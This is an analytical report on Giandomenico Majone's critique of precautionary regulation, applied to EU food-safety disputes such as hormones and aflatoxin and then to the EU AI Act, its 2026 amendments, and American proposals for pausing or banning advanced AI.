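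Majone feared that loose readings of the SPS agreement would make such bans impossible to challenge. The 1998 ruling shows that a panel can reject a measure for lack of evidence. But five provisional bans on hormones that the EU had restricted since the 1980s then survived a second round of litigation without a finding on whether they were lawful. The panel's errors caused much of that failure, so it is weak evidence that the Commission's reading of "provisional" kept the dispute system from working.

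### Peanuts and liver cancer

In the late 1990s the Commission proposed the limit on aflatoxin in crops that Majone saw as a burden on poor exporters. It allowed 2 parts per billion of aflatoxin B1, the most toxic form, compared with about 9 under the international guideline. Three World Bank economists, Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh, estimated that the proposed limit would cut exports of cereals, dried fruit and nuts from nine African countries to Europe by 64 per cent, or about $700 million a year. The limit would prevent 1.4 liver cancer deaths per billion people a year, which meant less than one death a year in the EU, where liver cancer killed about 33,000 people annually.

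Majone added that these exporters had few alternatives, because as former colonies they depended on European buyers and, unlike Brazil, could not easily switch to selling processed food. At about the same time, the Commission was advertising a plan to abolish tariffs on imports from the poorest countries. It had also written that the costs to examine were those "to the Community", which would leave African farmers out of the calculation.

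The value of lost exports does not measure the net loss to society, however. A farmer who loses a $100 sale to Europe but sells the same peanuts at home for $80 is $20 worse off. Farmers can also move land and labour into other crops, and other exporters may supply Europe instead. But European buyers may pay more, and if the most contaminated peanuts stay in Africa, the cancer risk shifts to people there.

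Majone's comparison could still hold after a large correction for this. The EU had about 375 million people, so the limit would have prevented roughly one death every two years. Even if the true loss were only a tenth of the $700 million, each death prevented would cost over $130 million. But the comparison depends on the export forecast, and later evidence counts against that forecast.

The forecast compared the proposed limit with the international guideline rather than with the limits European countries already had. Those ranged from 1 to 25 parts per billion, and many were well below the guideline. When the EU introduced a common limit of 2 parts per billion in 2002, it tightened the rules in some countries and relaxed them in the strictest ones. The actual change was therefore smaller than the one used to calculate the 64 per cent figure.

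*Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (Xiong and Beghin, 2012) found no evidence that the EU limit had significantly reduced African peanut exports. An earlier version, *Aflatoxin Redux* (Xiong and Beghin, 2010), describes the test, which used trade between nine African and 14 European countries from 1989 to 2006, including several years before and after the limit changed. Otsuki and colleagues had each country's limit for only a single year, so they could not separate its effect from other lasting differences between countries. They had also dropped every pair of countries that did not trade. In the newer data, 88 per cent of the possible flows of edible peanuts were zero. Leaving these out can distort the estimate and hides any exporters that the rules kept out entirely.

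Xiong and Beghin conclude that supply problems in Africa held back exports more than barriers to the European market did. They cite inspections that found some African shipments far above even the international limit, so the stricter European limit made no difference to those shipments. They also offer another possible explanation, that stricter rules raised exporters' costs but made European consumers more willing to buy African peanuts.

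For peanuts, the predicted collapse does not show up in the trade data. The study did not cover cereals or dried fruit, which the original forecast included, and an effect too small to detect could still hurt some farmers. Agyekum, in a dissertation at Auburn University, modelled the cost of complying with aflatoxin rules as a tax on imports. In that model, tighter European rules reduce sales from the United States and most other exporters, while China gains. A strict standard can therefore shift trade among foreign exporters without protecting any European producer.

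### The double standard

Majone bases his charge of a double standard on how little discretion the Commission left to member states. A government that wanted stricter rules than the common European ones had to justify them with new evidence or particular national circumstances, and the Community's scientific committees judged whether it had done so. In 1987 the Court of Justice struck down Germany's ban on additives in beer because the German authorities cited only the possible risks of additives in general. The Appellate Body later faulted the hormone ban for much the same reason.

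France's ban on British beef is a clearer example. In 1999 the EU lifted the ban it had imposed because of mad cow disease, but France kept its own and submitted new evidence from its food safety agency. The EU's scientific committee unanimously found no reason to change its advice, and in December 2001 the Court of Justice ruled against France. The Commission thus relied on its experts to overrule a cautious member state, although it had cancelled its experts' meetings on hormones when their findings were unwelcome. Wiener and Rogers describe the beef case in detail.

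Part of the difference is defensible. Member states vote on common rules and have agreed to share a market, while WTO members have never agreed on a common level of health protection. That explains why the EU may choose its own level of safety and France may not always do so. But Majone's charge holds for the standard of evidence, because none of this explains why evidence too weak for a French ban should be strong enough for a European one.

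Majone mentioned that Denmark was using the precautionary principle to defend stricter limits on food additives after the Commission had refused to allow those limits. In 2003 the Court of Justice annulled that refusal and accepted that a member state may rely on its own assessment of a risk, even if it differs from the EU's.

### Whether Europe is more cautious than America

Wiener and Rogers's findings don't fit well with the claim that the EU uses precaution mainly as a trade weapon. If it did, it should be stricter chiefly where foreign rivals stand to lose, but they found a more mixed pattern. The United States banned British cattle and some cattle products in 1989, before it had a single case of mad cow disease, while the EU waited until 1996. In 1999 American regulators turned away blood donors who had spent more than six months in Britain. They officially called this a "precautionary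 measure", although nobody had documented a case of the human form of the disease spreading through blood. The Red Cross expected to lose about 2 per cent of its donors because of the rule.

Wiener and Rogers were reluctant to rely on protectionism as an explanation. It explains the precautions on hormones and BST fairly well, but many precautions on both sides of the Atlantic, such as speed limits and gun laws, have little to do with trade. They also had a higher opinion of the 2000 communication than Majone did, and found it similar in many ways to the American government's own guidelines for regulation.

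Famous disputes make a poor sample, so for *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005) drew 100 risks at random from a list of almost 3,000 they had compiled from published studies. They scored whether Europe or the United States regulated each risk more strictly in every year from 1970 to 2004. On average they found no significant difference, though there was some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European caution after about 1990.

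The political scientist David Vogel sees a much larger shift. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of his argument, American rules were usually stricter from 1960 to 1990, for example on pesticides and car emissions, and European rules have usually been stricter since. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013) replied in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* that Vogel had generalised from prominent cases. In their sample of 100 risks, Europe and America were equally cautious throughout on about a third, and only 5 per cent showed a full reversal.

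The random sample is the better guide to regulation as a whole, and it undermines the idea that Europe is generally timid. But it gives an obscure workplace hazard the same weight as genetically modified food. Trading partners care about the risks that affect large markets, and a few prominent rules can cause most of the damage to trade. The averages are therefore stronger evidence against a broad cultural contrast than against Majone's complaint about particular trade disputes.

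### The same charge against EU rules on AI

In 2023, Nigel Cory and Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made a similar accusation, calling the EU's approach to AI standards protectionist. Standards matter because a company that follows the official European ones for high-risk systems is presumed to comply with the matching requirements of the AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies in which national standards organisations vote, to write them. It did not give the task to ETSI, the telecommunications standards body, where companies, including foreign ones, vote directly. That choice reduces foreign companies' formal influence, though their European subsidiaries can still take part through the national organisations.

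The American government has complained about European technology rules more broadly. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. The European laws he cited were those on online platforms and data protection. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office accused the EU of discriminating against American service companies through fines, taxes and directives. It named European firms that could face retaliation, including the French AI developer Mistral.

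On its face, the AI Act does not discriminate, because it applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Foreign providers of high-risk systems must appoint a representative in the EU, but this adds only a small cost for a large developer. The Act also stops member states from adding their own restrictions on AI systems unless it expressly allows them, as it does for remote biometric identification. Foreign companies also benefit from having one set of rules instead of 27. However, the Act does reproduce the double standard that Majone criticised, because the EU sets its own restrictions while limiting member states' freedom to do the same.

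The SPS agreement does not apply to AI. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade is more relevant, at least for AI built into products. It does not require a risk assessment, but it does require governments to base their technical rules on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Majone (2004), in *The Internationalization of Regulation*, illustrates the importance of this requirement with a dispute over sardines. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a species found in the Mediterranean. Peru, which sells a different species, won its case in 2002 because an international standard allowed the name for both. The panel could compare the EU rule with the standard without having to judge the science.

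The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models fall mainly on American companies, because they have built most of the largest models. A rule aimed purely at the danger of powerful models would have the same unequal effect. During the negotiations in 2023, France and Germany pressed for lighter rules on general-purpose models, partly out of concern for their own developers. They would hardly have done so if they had expected the rules to protect those developers.

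It would be evidence of protectionist intent if regulators pursued an American model while ignoring a European one with similar capabilities, or if lawmakers moved a threshold just enough to spare a European company. European standards might also depart from international ones in ways that raise foreigners' costs without making any system safer. Internal documents could show officials weighing the interests of domestic firms, as some did with BST. The number of American companies the Act affects cannot settle the question, because it would be high under either explanation.

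## The case against the EU AI Act as precautionary regulation

Few critics of the AI Act cite Majone. Bronwyn Howell of Victoria University of Wellington, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, is an exception. In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI*, which the institute published in September 2024, Howell traced the Act to the precautionary principle in the EU treaties and cited Majone for the charge that the principle lacks a sound logical foundation. Howell added that the principle could distort priorities and justify protectionism. This added claim closely follows Majone's abstract, but in the footnote Howell credits a 2001 article by environmental scientists who were sympathetic to precaution.

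Howell's own argument is about a change in technology. Older AI systems sort data or make predictions for a fixed purpose, such as scoring loan applications, so a developer can list most of what might go wrong. Large language models have no fixed purpose, and other companies adapt them in ways the original developer does not control. Howell therefore wants rules for specific applications rather than general rules for the technology.

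The AI Act already does much of this, because its high-risk duties depend on a system's use, such as hiring or marking exams. They do not apply to a language model that nobody intends for such a use. Howell's objection fits the rules for general-purpose models better, since those apply whatever the use. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, providers check their own systems and declare that they comply, although Howell wrote that high-risk systems need approval before sale and compared precautionary regulation to the licensing of drugs.

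The September report also relied on the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law on compensation for harm caused by AI. Howell wrote that it would make operators of high-risk systems liable even without fault. The European Parliament had recommended this in 2020, but the Commission's 2022 proposal kept liability based on fault and only made it easier for victims to prove their case. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew it later that year. A separate directive on defective products does make software producers liable without fault, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law.

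### Howell and Majone on uncertainty

A month after citing Majone, Howell based the case against current AI rules on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, a distinction Majone had rejected. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024) argues that risk management works only when people can estimate the probability and size of a harm, and that for generative AI they can estimate neither.

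The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Majone's argument from equal probabilities against Knight requires a list of possible events, and Howell claims that nobody can write a complete one for a language model. But Majone's broader advice, to use whatever information exists and weight it by its reliability, still counts against Howell's conclusion. For example, a developer can measure before release how often a model helps a tester write working attack software, and this harm should not be ignored just because others will come as a surprise.

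In AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), Howell had already proposed that regulators facing such uncertainty compare the worst outcome of releasing a technology with the worst outcome of withholding it, including the benefits people would forgo. This is close to the minimax reasoning that Majone attacked, although Howell applies it to both sides of the decision. Howell would block a release once "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. A supporter of precaution could accept that test, because it doesn't specify how much danger makes waiting imprudent.

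Howell proposed insurance for harms that nobody foresees. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI* quotes the suggestion of a compensation fund, possibly an international one. Private insurers set premiums using the probability and size of claims, which Howell considers unavailable. A public fund could charge developers a levy without those figures. It could compensate a patient misled by a faulty chatbot, but would be of little use if a catastrophe killed most of the people it was meant to compensate.

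### Similar arguments without Majone

The complaint that precaution holds back AI is older than the AI Act. *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, argued that restricting AI because of speculative harms would slow its development and adoption. It recommended letting innovation go ahead and addressing problems with targeted rules. This approach works best when harms are modest and reversible, because people can then correct mistakes. The essay appeared two years before the Commission proposed the Act and almost four years before ChatGPT, so it is evidence about the debate rather than about the law.

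Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the charge more influential in his September 2024 report to the Commission on European competitiveness. He wrote that many EU laws take "a precautionary approach" by prescribing business practices in advance to avert possible risks. His example was the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation. He noted that some leading models already exceeded the threshold.

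Draghi used "precautionary" for almost any rule that applies before harm occurs. That definition includes speed limits, even though the danger of fast driving is well established. In the narrower sense, a rule is precautionary only if the harm or its size is still scientifically uncertain. EU environmental law makes the same distinction when it lists precaution and prevention separately.

Draghi's example nevertheless meets the narrower definition. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Computation harms nobody by itself, and when legislators chose the figure, no study had established how dangerous a model trained with that much computation would be. But a developer may try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model is not dangerous despite its size, and the Commission may change the threshold as technology advances.

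### Whether the Act is precautionary

The AI Act does not name the precautionary principle, and it has no general clause like the one in EU food law that authorises provisional measures under uncertainty. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, the two quantities Majone wanted regulators to use. Providers of high-risk systems must estimate and evaluate the risks of their products and reduce them to an acceptable level.

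Legislators decided in advance which uses of AI count as high-risk and listed them in the Act. Suppose a company can show that its software for ranking job applicants makes fewer unfair decisions than human recruiters do. The software is still high-risk because recruitment is on the list. Providers can avoid the classification if a system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people. The Commission may add or remove uses as the evidence changes.

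In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) agrees that AI should be regulated according to risk but argues that the Act does not do so consistently. Ebers objects that legislators did not weigh the risks of AI against its benefits, had little empirical evidence for their risk categories, and closed those categories in advance. All three objections resemble Majone's. Ebers thinks regulators can correct most of these problems through guidelines and technical standards, without a new law. Ebers acknowledged support from CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, for an earlier version of the paper and described the research as independent. The funding is a reason to check the paper's claims, which readers can do against the text of the Act.

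The complaint about benefits is strongest for the bans. Howell pointed out that the Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, even if an assessment showed that they did more good than harm. The ban has an exception for medical and safety purposes, and it does not cover systems that detect physical states such as pain or fatigue.

This is partly because the Act protects rights as well as health. Grozdanovski and De Cooman, in *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!*, criticised the Commission's original proposal for defining risk in a way that left little role for empirical knowledge. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a dose will make ill, but there is no comparable measure of how far surveillance violates a worker's dignity. Someone who holds that some violations are wrong whatever the benefits will also reject Majone's method, which places every loss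 on one scale.

Evidence still matters when rights are at stake. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 4 per cent of qualified men and 9 per cent of qualified women. An auditor can measure that difference, though how serious it is remains a moral and legal question. Legislators could give more weight to such measurements without treating rights as something to trade for money.

Some legal scholars conclude that EU digital law has moved away from precaution. The precautionary principle was a response to gaps in scientific knowledge, whereas digital law assesses risk by its effect on constitutional values and on the balance of power between companies and citizens. On this view, only parts of the AI Act are precautionary, such as the bans and the computation threshold. This describes the Act better than Howell's or Draghi's account does, because the high-risk list covers many already documented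 harms, such as discrimination in hiring, and regulating those is closer to prevention than to precaution.

Other scholars want more precaution. They argue that when there isn't enough data to evaluate a risk fully, the precautionary principle is the most prudent legal way to protect fundamental rights, and that it could justify stopping platforms from using deepfake technology. Majone would have asked what people who use the same tools for film or satire would lose under such a ban.

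The clearest endorsement of the principle is in the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it to help developers comply with the Act, and signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, but Meta refused. In recital (g) of the Code's chapter on safety and security, the signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle, particularly for systemic risks where the data do not yet permit "a complete assessment". They accept that they should therefore consider where current trends in research and adoption are heading. Recital (c) requires efforts to assess and reduce a risk to be proportionate to that risk.

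This is more modest than a presumption against releasing new models. The developer first looks for dangers that may go slightly beyond what the evidence shows, then tests for them and adjusts its safeguards to the results. Forecasting has the same weakness as the dose-response curves Majone described, because several projections can fit the same data. The proportionality recital does not specify which projection a developer should choose, and one that always chose the most alarming would have no obvious limit.

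The Code also has less legal force than a technical standard. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission presents the Code as a comparable tool for compliance, but that only official European standards create a legal presumption that a developer has complied. The Commission has not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

Majone's critique is most relevant to the rules on the most capable models, because the evidence of harm is weakest there. But those rules also come closest to his exception for irreversible damage, at least if the feared catastrophes are plausible.

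### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission expected €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system costing about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The higher estimate is almost three times the 2021 total, but the two probably cover different tasks, so the difference does not show that costs have risen by that much. The higher estimate would add 14 to 24 per cent to the cost of a €170,000 system, but less than 1 per cent to that of a €5 million system.

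That difference supports Howell's point in *Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024) that heavy compliance costs favour wealthy companies. A rule meant to restrain powerful developers could protect them from smaller rivals. The strength of this effect depends on how much of the cost is fixed and how much a company can spread over several products.

These figures are forecasts, because the main high-risk duties do not yet apply. An estimate per system can understate the burden by leaving out costs such as those of a delayed launch or an abandoned product. It can also overstate the burden by including tests that a careful developer would have run anyway.

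The figures also leave out benefits. Suppose a hiring system has a 5 per cent chance of discriminating in a way that would cost applicants €1 million, and the rules halve that chance. The rules would then prevent an expected loss of €25,000, which is just above the low estimate of costs and well below the high one. Whether the rules are worthwhile in this example depends on which estimate is right and on the probability of discrimination, which nobody has measured.

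Weighing costs against benefits is even harder for the most capable models. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, consider how to evaluate AI regulation when its costs and benefits are very uncertain and the danger may be close to existential. A small change in the assumed probability of such a disaster can change the expected benefit of regulation by more than any plausible cost of compliance. The cost estimates for high-risk systems are therefore of little use in the dispute over rules for these models.

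### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply, the EU postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start date of the rules for listed uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and of those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

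The legislators explained that the burden of compliance was "heavier than expected" because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still working on the rest.

The amendments also reduce some of the duties. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whereas the original text required them to ensure that it was sufficient. Small and medium-sized companies may use a simpler quality management system, previously allowed only for the very smallest. The legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that software is not high-risk merely because it makes a product more convenient or efficient.

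Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. The new deadlines give companies substantial relief, but Raposo is right that they do not answer this more basic objection. Legislators postponed the duties because the means of complying were late. They did not re-examine whether each listed use is dangerous enough to belong on the list, which is the kind of review Majone's argument calls for.

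The same law added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). A provider that does not intend such use breaks the law only if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The legislators justified the bans by pointing to the spread of "nudification" apps, so they were responding to a harm that was already widespread, and Majone's critique gives no reason to object to that.

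The EU kept the original timetable for other parts of the Act. The duties to disclose chatbots and deepfakes have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT notes, though providers of some existing systems had until 2 December to mark AI-generated content. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The EU has therefore delayed the rules that deal largely with known harms, while its most precautionary rules are already in force.

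### Two American proposals

The SPS agreement requires precautionary food measures to be provisional, to seek further evidence and to be open to review. These conditions can also be used to compare AI proposals elsewhere. The comparison that follows is this report's own and was not made by Majone or the proposals' sponsors.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined a law for the leading AI companies. It would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training.

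The wait is clearly provisional. It also serves to gather evidence if evaluators test the model in the meantime, as the rest of the plan suggests they would. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, the harm would be 1,000 times the loss from waiting, and the tests would catch half of all dangerous models in time to prevent the harm. The wait then reduces the expected harm by 10 times the loss it causes (2 per cent × 50 per cent × 1,000). If the tests catch only one dangerous model in fifty, the reduction is only 0.4 times that loss, and the wait is not worthwhile.

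The review condition is harder to meet. If the wait always ends after 90 days, a company could proceed even when the tests were inconclusive. If officials can extend it until they are satisfied, it could last indefinitely, which was Majone's complaint about the Commission's reading of "provisional". A law could avoid both problems by allowing a fixed number of extensions and requiring officials to state what evidence would end the wait.

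Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems that show listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. An article in Reason that November argued that the bill would criminalise AI systems people already use.

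An outright ban meets the provisional condition only if the law sets an end date or says what evidence would lift it. The pause could meet the condition more easily, and the new department could carry out the research and reviews if Congress required it to. But a ban on development limits what researchers can learn. Toxicologists can keep studying a provisionally banned food additive in the laboratory, but researchers cannot test a superintelligent system that nobody may build, so they would have to rely on theory and on weaker systems. Amodei's wait avoids this problem because the stronger model already exists and evaluators can examine it.

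Supporters of the ban can reply that building the system may itself cause the disaster. If so, gathering the evidence that a test written for food safety requires would be too dangerous, even in a laboratory. Their case then depends on Majone's exception for irreversible damage, and they would have to show that the danger is plausible and close enough to justify giving up the benefits.
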